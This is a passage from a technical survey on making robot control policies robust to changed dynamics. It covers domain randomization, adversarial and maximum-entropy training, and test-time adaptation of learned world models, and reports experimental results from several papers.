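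After a sudden turn, swapping left and right in the model's statements reversed the robot's next turn in 68 to 84 percent of cases. The component that the probe had identified still accounted for less than 1 percent of the effect. Retraining had let the information affect the robot's actions in a different way, through the model's own statements.

The training data contained no pushes, gusts or drive-train bias. Success under gusts still improved in all four versions, and success under the drive-train bias improved in *Decompress* and *Commit*. No version improved significantly under a steady push. All these results come from simulation, with one retrained model and one training run per version, so how well the method works for other policies and on real robots is still unknown.

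### Sensing, memory and use

A policy can fail because its sensors don't provide the information it needs, because its memory doesn't retain that information, or because its actions don't depend on it. Each fault needs a different remedy, and a low success rate doesn't show which fault caused the failures.

Sensing can fail even when the camera works perfectly. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed mirrors in the simulated scenes of five robot policies. Success fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. To check whether the robots were failing because they bumped into the mirrors, the researchers replaced the mirrors with non-reflective panels of the same shape. Between 50 and 88 percent of the failures specific to mirrors happened without recorded contact with the panel. The robots' movements suggested they were reaching for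 reflections or misjudging where the real objects were. A sharper camera would also capture the reflection more sharply, so a touch sensor, another viewpoint or training in scenes with mirrors would be more useful.

When a policy fails because its memory loses detail, a better sensor helps little if the network compresses the new readings in the same way. The designer can keep more detail from recent images or store a direct measurement of the robot's motion. In other cases, such as large rotations in Uni-NaVid, the information is available when the network selects an action but has no effect on it. Training then has to make the action depend on that information. A gyroscope would measure Uni-NaVid's rotation more accurately, but the robot could still turn the wrong way if the reading didn't affect its action.

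## Training a policy for a range of worlds

A designer who expects conditions to vary can train a policy across many simulated worlds, train it against an adversary, or make it plan pessimistically with a learned model. These approaches aim at different criteria of robustness, and each can make the policy worse if the designer chooses the range of disturbances badly.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization needs a simulator with adjustable parameters, such as friction, mass, motor strength and sensor delay. The designer gives each parameter a range, and the training program then repeats three steps:

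1. Draw a value for every parameter at random from its range.
2. Run the policy in the resulting world for one episode.
3. Update the policy's weights to raise its return.

Each world counts in proportion to how often the program draws it, so the method maximizes average return.

He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace the method to 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters. In 2018, Peng and colleagues randomized mass, friction, damping and delay in simulation, and their policy pushed objects on a real robot without further training. The same year, Tan and colleagues found that randomizing the dynamics was not enough to transfer a policy to their four-legged robot. They also had to improve the simulator's model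 of the motors.

Training in varied worlds can reduce a policy's performance under nominal conditions, and the size of the loss varies. *GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a quadrotor that balances a pendulum. One trained with fixed parameters, the other with masses, inertias and motor response times that varied by up to 10 percent. In 1,000 randomized test episodes, the randomized policy averaged 643 points and the fixed one 440. The randomized policy's return during training was 7 percent lower, but it trained in more varied worlds, so this figure doesn't isolate the loss under nominal conditions. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with and without randomization performed about equally well in simulation.

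Policies that search with a learned model can also benefit from training across varied worlds, although a model that can't distinguish between its training worlds predicts their average. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, with PPO and SAC, which don't, on 18 simulated control tasks at five levels of randomization. All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, but the effect depended on the task, the width of the ranges and the test conditions. No algorithm had a consistent advantage.

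Domain randomization fails when the real world contains an effect that the simulator can't vary, such as a floor on which the robot keeps sliding. It can also produce a policy that fails in rare worlds. If wet floors make up 1 percent of training, always failing on them lowers average success by only one percentage point. If the training ranges are very wide, a policy that can't identify which world it is in may act too cautiously in all of them.

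### When randomization transfers

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) asked how much return a policy trained for a range of simulated worlds loses in the real world. In their basic setting, the simulator offers M worlds, one of which is the real world, and training finds the policy with the highest average return over all M. They measure the loss as regret, the difference between the best possible return in the real world and the policy's return there, over a task of H steps.

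The proof compares the randomized policy with one that gathers evidence about which world it is in and acts on what it learns. Suppose this comparison policy's regret is at most C in every world. The randomized policy's average return is at least as high, so its average regret is also at most C. Since regret is never negative, the randomized policy's regret in any single world is at most M × C.

The remaining task is to bound C. If some action clearly distinguishes each pair of worlds, the comparison policy can identify the real one quickly, and regret grows only with a power of log H. If some worlds are nearly identical, the bound for the randomized policy is

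regret ≤ constant × D × √( M³ H log(MH) )

where D limits the expected number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other. The reward per step is at most 1, so the worst possible regret is H. The square root means that the average loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer.

The result depends on D being finite, which means that the agent can undo its mistakes. For example, a robot that falls down the stairs can't recover to use what it learned about the slippery floor. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition, regret can grow in proportion to H. The policy also needs memory to identify which world it is in.

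Finally, the training worlds must include some close to the real one. For continuous ranges, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing such a world. Doubling the ranges of ten independent, uniformly distributed parameters makes this probability 1,024 times smaller. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual loss may grow much less, but it gives a reason not to widen ranges needlessly.

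### The Rubik's Cube hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI combined randomization with memory. An existing program computed which faces of the cube to turn, while the learned policy had to carry out the turns with a five-fingered hand without dropping the cube. The policy used an LSTM, a recurrent network whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. A separate network estimated the cube's position from three cameras.

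Both networks were trained only in simulation. When trained without randomized images, the camera network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomized images, its errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

In an earlier project, the team had tuned the ranges by hand. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) instead adjusts them during training. For the policy, it starts with a single world based on measurements of the real hand, then repeats these steps:

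1. Choose one parameter, set it to the lower or upper end of its current range, and draw the others at random.
2. Run the policy in this world and record how many goals it achieves.
3. After enough results for that end of the range, compare their average with two thresholds. If it is above the higher threshold, move the end outward. If it is below the lower one, move it inward.

Meanwhile, the policy keeps training on worlds drawn from the current ranges. A range stops growing when the policy no longer performs well enough at the edge of that range.

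The researchers first tested ADR on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to as many as 50 target orientations in a row. The table gives the average number achieved, over 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

| Training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, early | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, middle | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, same training time as hand-tuned | 40.5 | 13.3 |
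| ADR, longest and largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated tests sampled worlds from the same hand-tuned ranges used to train the hand-tuned policy, so its high score in simulation did not predict its failure on the real hand. A policy from the earlier project had averaged 18.8 on the real hand, but only 4.0 when the team retested it after changing the hardware, which suggests that hand-tuned ranges can fit one version of a robot.

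ADR widened its ranges during training, so most rows differ in both range and training time. The fairest comparison is between the hand-tuned policy, which achieved 2.7 orientations, and the ADR policy with the same training time and settings, which achieved 13.3.

The Rubik's Cube test was a sequence of 43 flips and face turns, as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. The best policy averaged 26.8 moves and finished the sequence in 2 of 10 trials (95 percent interval for the success rate: 6 to 51 percent). A policy with hand-tuned ranges averaged 1.8 moves, though with much less training. The best result also relied on sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand did not finish the sequence in any of 10 trials. Training took months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

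### Adjustment without weight updates

Akkaya and colleagues then tested whether the policy learned about its surroundings during a trial. In 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. In separate experiments, the researchers intervened after the 10th and 30th flips:

- When they reset the LSTM's memory, flips became slower and then sped up again. The hand rarely dropped the cube, probably because it already had a good grip.
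- When they changed the dynamics but left the memory intact, flips also slowed down and then recovered. Failures were more common than after a memory reset, probably because the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old dynamics.
- When they disabled a random joint, the failure rate jumped and then gradually declined.

The weights stayed fixed, so the adjustment took place in the LSTM's internal state, which can serve as a belief state. The reward had no term for friction or cube size. But in varied worlds, a policy that uses the results of the last few flips gets more reward than one that treats every world alike, so training favors weights that make the policy collect and use this information. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that this happens when there are too many different worlds for the network to memorize a solution for each.

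Probes of the network's internal state support this explanation. At the start of a trial, their predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were barely better than chance, but within ten seconds they were correct more than 80 percent of the time. Accuracy was only 50 to 60 percent for the cube's mass, which may matter less to the task. A probe can detect information that a network doesn't use, as the experiments with Uni-NaVid showed, but resetting this network's memory also slowed the hand down.

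When a joint broke during a trial, the policy never quite did as well as when the joint had been broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The policy's memory may have become hard to revise after storing information about an intact hand. Alternatively, the policy may have had less time to learn about the fault, since a joint broken from the start gave it at least ten more flips to do so.

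A calculation shows how the first explanation could work. Suppose the evidence from each movement triples the odds of the joint's true condition. After 20 movements with a working joint, the odds that it works have risen by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If the joint then breaks, and the estimate assumes that joints never change during a trial, returning to the original odds takes another 20 movements. Resetting the memory when the joint breaks would help test this explanation. If the hand then recovered faster, the old information was probably slowing its recovery. A designer who expects faults during operation should therefore also introduce them partway through training episodes.

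### Adversarial training

In domain randomization with fixed ranges, the choice of worlds doesn't depend on how well the policy is doing. Adversarial training adds a second player that looks for the most harmful disturbances:

1. Keep the adversary fixed and train the policy to raise its return.
2. Keep the policy fixed and train the adversary to lower that return, within a limit on its strength.
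3. Repeat.

Adversarial training with a perfect adversary maximizes the worst-case return over the disturbances the adversary can produce. In a well-known 2017 version by Pinto and colleagues, the adversary applies destabilizing forces to the robot. EPOpt, a related method without an adversary, draws worlds from a collection of models and concentrates training on those in which the policy does badly, which optimizes conditional value at risk (CVaR). He and Xu point out that the resulting caution is useful when the real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

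The adversary's strength is hard to set. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, tested the noisy criterion of Tessler and colleagues, which blends the adversary's action with the agent's. Giving the adversary a 0.2 share of the blended action clearly lowered the nominal return of some simulated robots, including Hopper, while a share of 0.01 preserved it. When the robots' masses changed, policies trained against the stronger adversary did better in most environments. However, Liu and colleagues measured each policy relative to its own return at the original mass, so a policy could score better partly because its nominal return was lower.

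Their remedy adjusts the adversary's share during training based on the distance between the two players' actions. According to the text, the attack should weaken when the actions are close, but the printed formula strengthens it when the distance falls below its running average. The published code is worth checking before anyone reuses the method.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) replaces the second player with a penalty on actions whose value depends strongly on uncertain physical parameters. The method also lets parameters vary more if they affect the value more. In one example, a particle moves toward a target along the direction (−0.8, −0.6). The method lets friction vary by up to 0.8 units horizontally and 0.6 vertically, because horizontal friction affects progress more.

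Adversarial training can fail because the adversary makes the task impossible or destabilizes learning. It also doesn't protect against changes the adversary can't produce.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Some robustness is possible without an adversary. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. It maximizes

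J(π; p, r) = E[ Σ ( r(s, a) + α × entropy of π in state s ) ]

where p stands for the dynamics and α sets the weight of the entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions. SAC is a widely used algorithm of this kind. A policy trained this way tends to learn several ways of doing a task, and some of them may still work after a change.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turned this intuition into a theorem. For positive rewards, a task of T steps and α = 1, they prove that

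min J(π; p̃, r) ≥ T × exp( J(π; p, r̄) )

where the minimum is over all dynamics p̃ in a certain set around the training dynamics p. The reward on the right is a pessimistic version of the original:

r̄ = (1/T) log r + entropy of the next state

The logarithm heavily penalizes rewards near zero, and the entropy term favors states where the outcome is already uncertain, which are harder for an adversary to exploit. Training on r̄ therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the original objective across the set, and this set grows with the policy's entropy.

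The guarantee applies to r only when the policy trains on r̄, not on r itself. Calculating r̄ requires knowing how random the dynamics are, unless the randomness is the same everywhere. The guarantee's set of dynamics differs from a KL set. The distance that defines the guarantee's set becomes infinite if a transition that was possible in training becomes impossible, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover a new solid obstacle.

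The experiments went beyond the theorem. In a puck-pushing task, the maximum-entropy policy often got around a new barrier, while a standard policy almost always hit it. In a peg-insertion task, the researchers searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Both policies coped with small displacements, only the maximum-entropy policy coped with 1.5 or 2 centimeters, and neither coped with more. When the puck moved during an episode, only the policy with the largest entropy weight withstood large displacements. SAC showed no consistent advantage in the comparison by Hamed and colleagues, which is a further reason not to assume that any maximum-entropy algorithm will be robust.

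### Pessimistic planning with a learned model

An agent that already has a learned model can become more robust without retraining. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start with an agent trained under nominal conditions. It has a policy, a value function V that estimates future return, and an ensemble of models that predict the next state. Before each action, the agent does the following:

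1. It generates candidate action sequences, starting from the trained policy's suggestions.
2. For each candidate, a model predicts the next state s′. The planner adds a small error δ to it and adjusts δ to lower V(s′ + δ), while keeping its length within a fixed radius. One to three adjustments are enough.
3. It predicts the following state from this worsened one, and repeats the process up to N steps ahead.
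4. If two models in the ensemble disagree by more than a threshold h, it stops looking further ahead along that sequence.
5. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus the value of the last state, and shifts the search toward the better ones. After seven rounds, it executes the first action and starts over.

The radius defines a transport set around the model's prediction, so the method approximates worst-case planning. However, V is the value under nominal conditions, not the robust value. When N = 1, the calculation corresponds to one step of the robust Bellman equation, but this correspondence is not guaranteed for longer predictions.

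Herremans and colleagues tested the method on Hopper and on Reacher, a simulated arm, with five trained agents for each. They changed Hopper's torso mass and friction, and Reacher's damping and gear ratio, separately and together. Pessimistic planning reduced the loss of return in all cases.

Removing the stopping rule made the agent do worse on Reacher than the original policy did without planning, because the planner relied on predictions for situations that the models had not learned. Ordinary planning, with the stopping rule but without the pessimistic errors, helped considerably on Reacher but often did not help on Hopper.

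The size of the errors also mattered. On Hopper with a changed torso mass, results were good for radii between 0.045 and 0.075 but worse at 0.12. A larger radius protects against larger changes, but it also takes the models further from their training data. Looking further ahead helped on Hopper until prediction errors built up. These errors became severe beyond 70 steps, and the final setting was 40 steps.

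Tuning the method meant raising the radius until nominal performance collapsed, lowering h to restore it, and repeating this until robustness stopped improving. This requires perturbed tests, which should differ from those used to report the final result. Planning is also slow. With N = 20, each Hopper action took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds on the graphics processors tested, while actions in the simulator are 0.008 seconds apart.

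Planning for the worst case can also prevent a planner from getting started. In *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization*, Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. It tried 128 action sequences at a time in up to 64 randomized models and ranked the sequences by their average, worst or best result across the models. In 20 simulated trials per setting, ranking by the worst result generally performed worst. The pusher often stalled under this method, and performance declined as the number of models grew. Ranking by the best result usually performed best.

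Esteban and colleagues illustrate this with two sequences. The first has costs of 1, 8 and 9 in three models, and the second has a cost of 4 in all of them. Planning for the worst case favors the second sequence, which may never move the block. The first makes useful contact in at least one model, and if it fails, the planner can try again from a new reading. This was a preliminary study of one task and one planner. The planner's optimism would be dangerous near a staircase, where the robot may not get a second attempt.

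### Choosing the ranges

The designer should first measure whatever can be measured, then randomize what remains uncertain. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends this order for tasks that need speed or precision. If the delivery robot's wheels have a known delay of 40 milliseconds, training the policy for delays of 0 to 200 milliseconds only makes the task harder.

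Logs from the real robot can help to set the ranges. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyze a method that chooses the distribution q of simulator parameters ξ that makes the recorded transitions most likely:

maximize Σ log E[ P(s′ | s, a, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from q

They prove that q converges to the true parameters as the data grow, provided that the simulator can represent the real world and different parameter values produce different data. The second condition fails if, for example, the logs contain only accelerations, because a weak motor then looks the same as a heavy load.

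Even when the method works, the fitted distribution eventually shrinks to a single point. Like a confidence set, it then does not cover changes that occur after training, so the designer has to add that variation separately.

Parameters should vary together where physics links them. Static friction, which resists the start of sliding, can't be lower than dynamic friction, which acts during sliding. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* describes the standard procedure, which draws the two independently and, if the dynamic value is higher, lowers it to match the static one. If both have the same uniform range, the two values end up equal in half of all training worlds. The project instead drew dynamic friction first, then static friction from the part of its range above that value.

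ADR still requires such judgments. It widens a parameter's range as long as the policy performs well enough, even if the new values could not occur in reality, and it draws most parameters independently. Physical limits on the ranges would keep it from training the policy in impossible worlds.

The last step is to train policies with several range widths and compare them. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports forward-speed errors for a humanoid robot of 0.35 meters per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The designer should test each policy under nominal conditions and on held-out perturbations. If a wider range lowers nominal performance without improving the held-out results, the narrower one is the better choice.

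## Planning with a learned world model after the dynamics change

The real dynamics can lie outside the training ranges, however wide those are. An agent that plans with a world model can then correct the model during deployment. This test-time adaptation tries to remove the model's errors, whereas pessimistic planning makes the agent cautious about them. Adaptation is difficult because the agent can learn only from the few transitions it experiences after the change.

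### Planning in a latent space

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a world model that predicts an internal representation of the next camera image instead of the image itself. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, describe its two main parts. An encoder E turns the image oₜ into a list of numbers zₜ, called the latent state. A predictor f estimates the next latent state from the present one and the action. Both learn from recorded transitions, without rewards, by minimizing

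‖ f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁ ‖²

An encoder that gave every image the same latent state would make this error zero, but the model would be useless. To prevent this collapse, designers either stop training from adjusting the encoder through the target zₜ₊₁ or add a loss term that keeps the latent states varied.

The simplest way to set such a model a task is to give it a picture of the desired result. To send the delivery robot to its charging station, an engineer could supply a photograph taken from the parking position. The planner encodes the photograph as z_goal and looks for the actions that minimize

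Σ αₖ ‖ ẑₜ₊ₖ − z_goal ‖²

where ẑ stands for predicted latent states and the weights αₖ set how much each future step counts. A common search procedure, the cross-entropy method, samples many action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again around them. The robot acts on the winning sequence through model-predictive control (MPC).

A planner can use a learned reward instead of a goal image. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network before deployment to estimate the task score from a latent state. The planner samples 256 action sequences, keeps the best 32, repeats this six times and chooses the sequence with the highest predicted score. A new task requires new scored examples.

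### How a wrong model ranks plans

A planner chooses by comparing plans, so an error in the model matters when it changes how the plans rank. Suppose the charging station is one meter to the east, and a wiring fault turns every command 90 degrees to the left. The old model predicts that the command "east" takes the robot to the station and that "south" leaves it about 1.4 meters away. In reality, "east" moves the robot north and "south" moves it east, to the station. The planner therefore wrongly ranks "east" above "south". A more thorough search doesn't help, because it relies on the same wrong predictions.

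Zhang and colleagues show such reversals in simulation. From the same starting point, they made plan A with the frozen model and plan B with a model adapted to the new dynamics. The frozen model predicted a higher score for A, but B did better when they executed both. The adapted model ranked the plans correctly. Both models used the same reward network, so the difference in ranking came from the predicted dynamics.

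Many prediction errors don't change how the planner ranks actions. On the polished floor that shortens every move by a fifth, moving toward the goal still ranks above moving away from it. In a simulated maze, the frozen planner of Wang and colleagues reached 84 percent of its goals under nominal conditions, 82 percent when they cut the agent's mass to a fifth and 76 percent when they raised the damping twentyfold. The model also received the last three frames, which may have revealed how the agent was moving. The changes in *JPEA-TTT* mostly redirect commands or their effects, and they lowered performance far more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the frozen model's average score over four tasks fell from 0.679 under the original dynamics to 0.267 under the changed ones.

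### Why training on many worlds can produce an average

Training the model on many kinds of dynamics doesn't solve the problem if the model can't tell which kind it faces. Let h be everything the predictor receives, such as three frames and three actions, and let z′ be the next latent state. For any prediction p, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E‖ z′ − p ‖² = E‖ z′ − m ‖² + ‖ m − p ‖²

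where m is the mean of z′ given h. Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p = m, so training pushes the predictor toward the mean. If ξ denotes the hidden dynamics, this mean is

m = Σ P(ξ | h) E[ z′ | h, ξ ]

with the sum over all the training worlds. Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, use this argument to explain why plans get worse when the current world differs from the average. If h identifies the world, one probability is close to 1 and the average does no harm. If it doesn't, the prediction can be an outcome that no world produces. Suppose half of the training robots turn every command 90 degrees to the left and the other half turn it 90 degrees to the right. The command "east" then leads north or south equally often, and on average the robot stays where it is. The same holds for every other command, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them.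 A model that predicts a full distribution would include both outcomes, but it still couldn't tell which to expect.

Pinon and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel (LeWM), a JEPA model originally trained in a single world, on 5,200 variations of PushT, a task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. In test worlds within the training range, retraining lowered success from 64.9 to 56.3 percent. The same kind of retraining raised success from 71.4 to 87.3 percent on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. The retrained model did worse than the original in 14 of the 24 combinations of task, test group and model type. OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand, by contrast, benefited from varied training because its recurrent network could accumulate information about its surroundings throughout each trial.

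### Updating the weights within an episode

Each action shows what the present dynamics really do, and AdaJEPA uses this evidence immediately:

1. Search for an action sequence with the current model.
2. Execute its first few actions and encode the resulting image.
3. Take one gradient step that lowers the prediction error on the five most recent transitions, changing only the last layers of the encoder and predictor.
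4. Search again with the updated model, and restore the original weights when the episode ends.

The method needs no rewards. It updates the predictor in every episode, so it needs no signal that anything has changed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the update added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each search. It helped most when the original training was limited. With 1,000 training trajectories of a single block shape, the success rate on that shape rose from 28.1 to 60.8 percent. In mazes with unfamiliar walls, it rose from 49.3 to 55.3 percent, and to 70.7 percent when the researchers updated the predictor's first layer instead of its last.

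The results for changed dynamics are much weaker. Success rose from 82.0 to 86.7 percent with the lighter agent and from 76.0 to 78.7 percent with the higher damping. These gains are about as large as the variation between sets of test episodes. On the eight harder changes in *JEPA-TTT*, a version of AdaJEPA without goal images averaged 0.297, barely above the frozen model's 0.267.

AdaJEPA also did little to improve the retrained LeWM in Pinon and colleagues' tests. On PushT within the training range, LeWM scored 55.0 percent with AdaJEPA's updates and 56.3 percent without them. But each episode lasted 50 simulator steps and each plan covered 25, so the agent planned only twice and could use just one update. AdaJEPA did better on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, where it was tested with a different JEPA model that replanned up to ten times per episode. It raised success from 70.8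 to 79.1 percent within the training range and from 22.8 to 28.2 percent under kinds of change that never occurred in training. It did not help when parameters that had varied in training went beyond their training range, or when several changes occurred together.

### Keeping the updates

JEPA-TTT keeps the updated predictor, the optimizer's internal state and all recorded transitions from one episode to the next. A fault may last for months, and resetting the model after each episode would discard what the agent has learned about it. The method freezes the encoder and the reward network, so that the meaning of a latent state and the definition of success stay fixed while the predicted dynamics change. The agent updates the predictor at most once per search, using 64 short sequences drawn from everything it has recorded since deployment.

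Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two changes in each of four tasks, with 500 episodes per change:

- In PushT, either the disc's commands or the block's response to contact turned by 90 degrees.
- In Two-Room, where the agent has to find a doorway, commands turned by up to 75 degrees depending on its position.
- In Reacher, motor commands turned by up to 155 or 165 degrees depending on the arm's configuration.
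- In Cube, the commands for different directions either interfered with one another or arrived one step late and on the wrong axis.

The best score improved for all eight changes, rising from 0.267 to 0.678 on average, and the prediction error fell by an average of 83 percent. The best score is the highest of ten evaluations during deployment, so it somewhat overstates the method's performance. The average score over the whole deployment was 0.571.

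The average score after recovery happens to match the frozen model's 0.679 under the original dynamics, but the results differ greatly between tasks. Reacher originally scored almost 1 but recovered only to 0.758 and 0.688. PushT rose from 0.080 and 0.127 to 0.490 and 0.619, well above its original 0.268. Extra practice explains part of PushT's gain, because 500 more episodes under the original dynamics also raised its score from 0.268 to 0.360.

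A separate experiment isolated the benefit of keeping the updates by comparing two models that made the same number of updates on data from the current episode. The model that kept its updated weights reached an average best score of 0.729, compared with 0.289 for the one that reset them. The first model also beat the main method, although it didn't reuse old episodes. It trained on batches of eight instead of 64, so it probably made many more updates from the same experience.

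Pinon and colleagues got the opposite result with AdaJEPA. Carrying its weights from one episode to the next lowered success on PushT by 21 to 59 percentage points compared with resetting them. Their version used ten times JEPA-TTT's learning rate and also updated the encoder, so the prediction targets could drift. A version with a frozen encoder, a low learning rate and reuse of old transitions avoided this drop but did about as well as no adaptation. The two papers also used different environments and numbers of episodes, so they don't establish which of these choices matters most. They do show that removing the reset doesn't reliably improve the model.

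JEPA-TTT needs a lot of experience. In PushT, 500 episodes amount to 150,000 actions, or more than four hours at ten actions per second. Zhang and colleagues tested only a single, permanent change, so they did not measure how well the adapted model would do if the old dynamics returned.

### A small correction from three episodes

Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, used far less experience to adapt a model on a real robot arm that pushes a box to a marker. The frozen model succeeded in 86.7 percent of runs. A hidden weight that shifted the box's center of mass reduced this to zero, and a cloth under half of the track reduced it to 3.3 percent.

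The method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds several small networks, some that adjust the calculation inside the predictor and one that corrects its output. Together they have 4.5 percent as many parameters as the predictor, and they have no effect at first. After each of three episodes, the program trains the inner networks for 25 steps to reduce the prediction error, then trains the output network for another 25.

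The three episodes contained only 24 frames in total. The robot then succeeded in 90 percent of 30 runs with the shifted weight (95 percent interval: 74 to 97 percent) and in all 30 with the cloth (89 to 100 percent). Fine-tuning the whole predictor also reached 100 percent with the cloth, but only 20 percent with the shifted weight. In simulation, the new method averaged 56.7 percent with the shifted weight, and the results varied considerably between its three training runs.

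A further test showed that lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better control. Suliga and colleagues trained one correction on the ordinary box and another on the box with the shifted weight. On the shifted box, the first correction reduced prediction error 95 percent as much as the second for the side camera and 72 percent as much for the wrist camera. Yet the robot succeeded in only 6 percent of simulated runs with the first correction, compared with 72 percent with the second. Evidently, a push's success depended on which way the box would turn, and most of the prediction error had little to do with that. An engineer should therefore test an adapted model by planning with it, not only by measuring its predictions. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) uses the planning goal in the update. It keeps candidate action sequences fixed while the model's weights change and recomputes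 where those sequences lead, so the update can take their distance from the goal into account.

The correction is specific to one change. With the correction for the shifted weight still active, success on the ordinary box fell from 85.3 to 54 percent. Because the original model's parameters are unchanged, removing the correction restores the old model exactly, but someone has to notice that the weight is gone. A correction learned in simulation also had no success on the real robot.

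### Inferring the physics from a trial

Another approach trains the model in advance to recognize different dynamics, so its weights can stay fixed during deployment. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short clip of the robot trying random or scripted actions in the new scene. A network compresses the clip into a single vector, which the predictor takes as input for every prediction. The robot can reuse the vector until the physics changes.

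The training data has to record which trajectories came from the same world, but it doesn't need to include that world's friction or mass. For each transition, the training program picks a clip from another episode in the same world. The transition and the clip show different movements and share only the physics, so the network can use the clip to reduce its prediction error only by extracting information about the physics.

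Luo and colleagues trained on 135 settings and tested on 15 new ones, with 75 planning tasks in each environment. The table gives success rates in percent for one world model, DINO-WM.

| | Push-T, center of mass | Reacher, joint damping | BeerPong, bounce | FetchSlide, mass, friction and drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the physics | 53.3 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 26.7 |
| Longer recent history | 54.7 | 56.0 | 50.7 | 24.0 |
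| Exploratory clip | 62.7 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| True physical values | 60.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 |

The clip provided most of the benefit of knowing the true values in BeerPong, where a robot bounces a ball into a cup, but only about a quarter of it in Reacher. A longer history of the current episode helped little. The robot also has to make informative contact while exploring, since it can't learn anything about a box's weight if it never touches the box. A delivery robot, for example, could do a few braking tests away from the stairs at the start of a round.

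A robot can also use its failed attempts as exploration. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a policy that selects actions directly instead of planning. The policy and a model that predicts the outcome of each attempt share a vector q, which represents the hidden physics. After an attempt, the program adjusts q by gradient descent so that the model better fits all the outcomes so far. The network weights don't change, and the policy uses the new q for its next attempt. During training, the program runs these adjustments first and then rewards the network for matching the correct next action, so the network learns to use errors to improve its actions.

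When picking up a bar with an unknown center of mass, this policy needed 2.8 attempts on average, compared with 5.0 for a similar policy without adaptation. On doors that looked alike but opened in different ways, it succeeded in 97 percent of trials, compared with 61 percent without adaptation and 68 percent for a network that took the past attempts directly as input. Adaptation worked less well for values missing from the training data. When two parts of the center-of-mass range were left out of training, the policy needed 4.6 attempts in those parts, close to the 5.0 without adaptation. Training also required correct actions, which Li and colleagues obtained from a simulator where the hidden physics was known.

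### A memory of past transitions

LeMémoire collects the evidence while the robot does its normal work. After each action, it stores the recent latent states and actions, the latent state that followed, and the original model's error in predicting that state. Before every search, a network called the reader condenses all stored transitions into a short code, which the predictor uses as an extra input. No weights change, and the memory carries over from one episode to the next. The predictor still averages over possible worlds, but with the code it can exclude most of those that don't fit the robot's experience.

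Pinon and colleagues built a test collection, ShiftedWorlds, with 82 conditions in PushT, Reacher and Cube, each with 150 episodes. The conditions fall into four groups: values within the training range, values outside it, kinds of change that never occurred in training (such as a tilted table), and combinations of changes. The table gives success rates in percent with LeWM. The second column shows the model retrained on many worlds without a memory, and the last shows GCBC, a fixed policy that imitates recorded actions.

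| Test group | No memory | AdaJEPA | PhysiCalWorld | LeMémoire | Imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, in range | 56.3 | 55.0 | 82.2 | 86.3 | 74.0 |
| PushT, out of range | 50.3 | 48.8 | 66.4 | 72.3 | 62.3 |
| PushT, new kinds | 66.5 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 74.3 |
| PushT, combinations | 32.0 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 53.2 | 27.7 |
| Reacher, in range | 49.9 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 80.5 | below 3 |
| Reacher, out of range | 18.3 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 28.9 | below 3 |
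| Reacher, new kinds | 14.1 | 14.7 | 16.1 | 35.7 | not measured |
| Reacher, combinations | 34.3 | 36.8 | 33.2 | 39.7 | below 3 |
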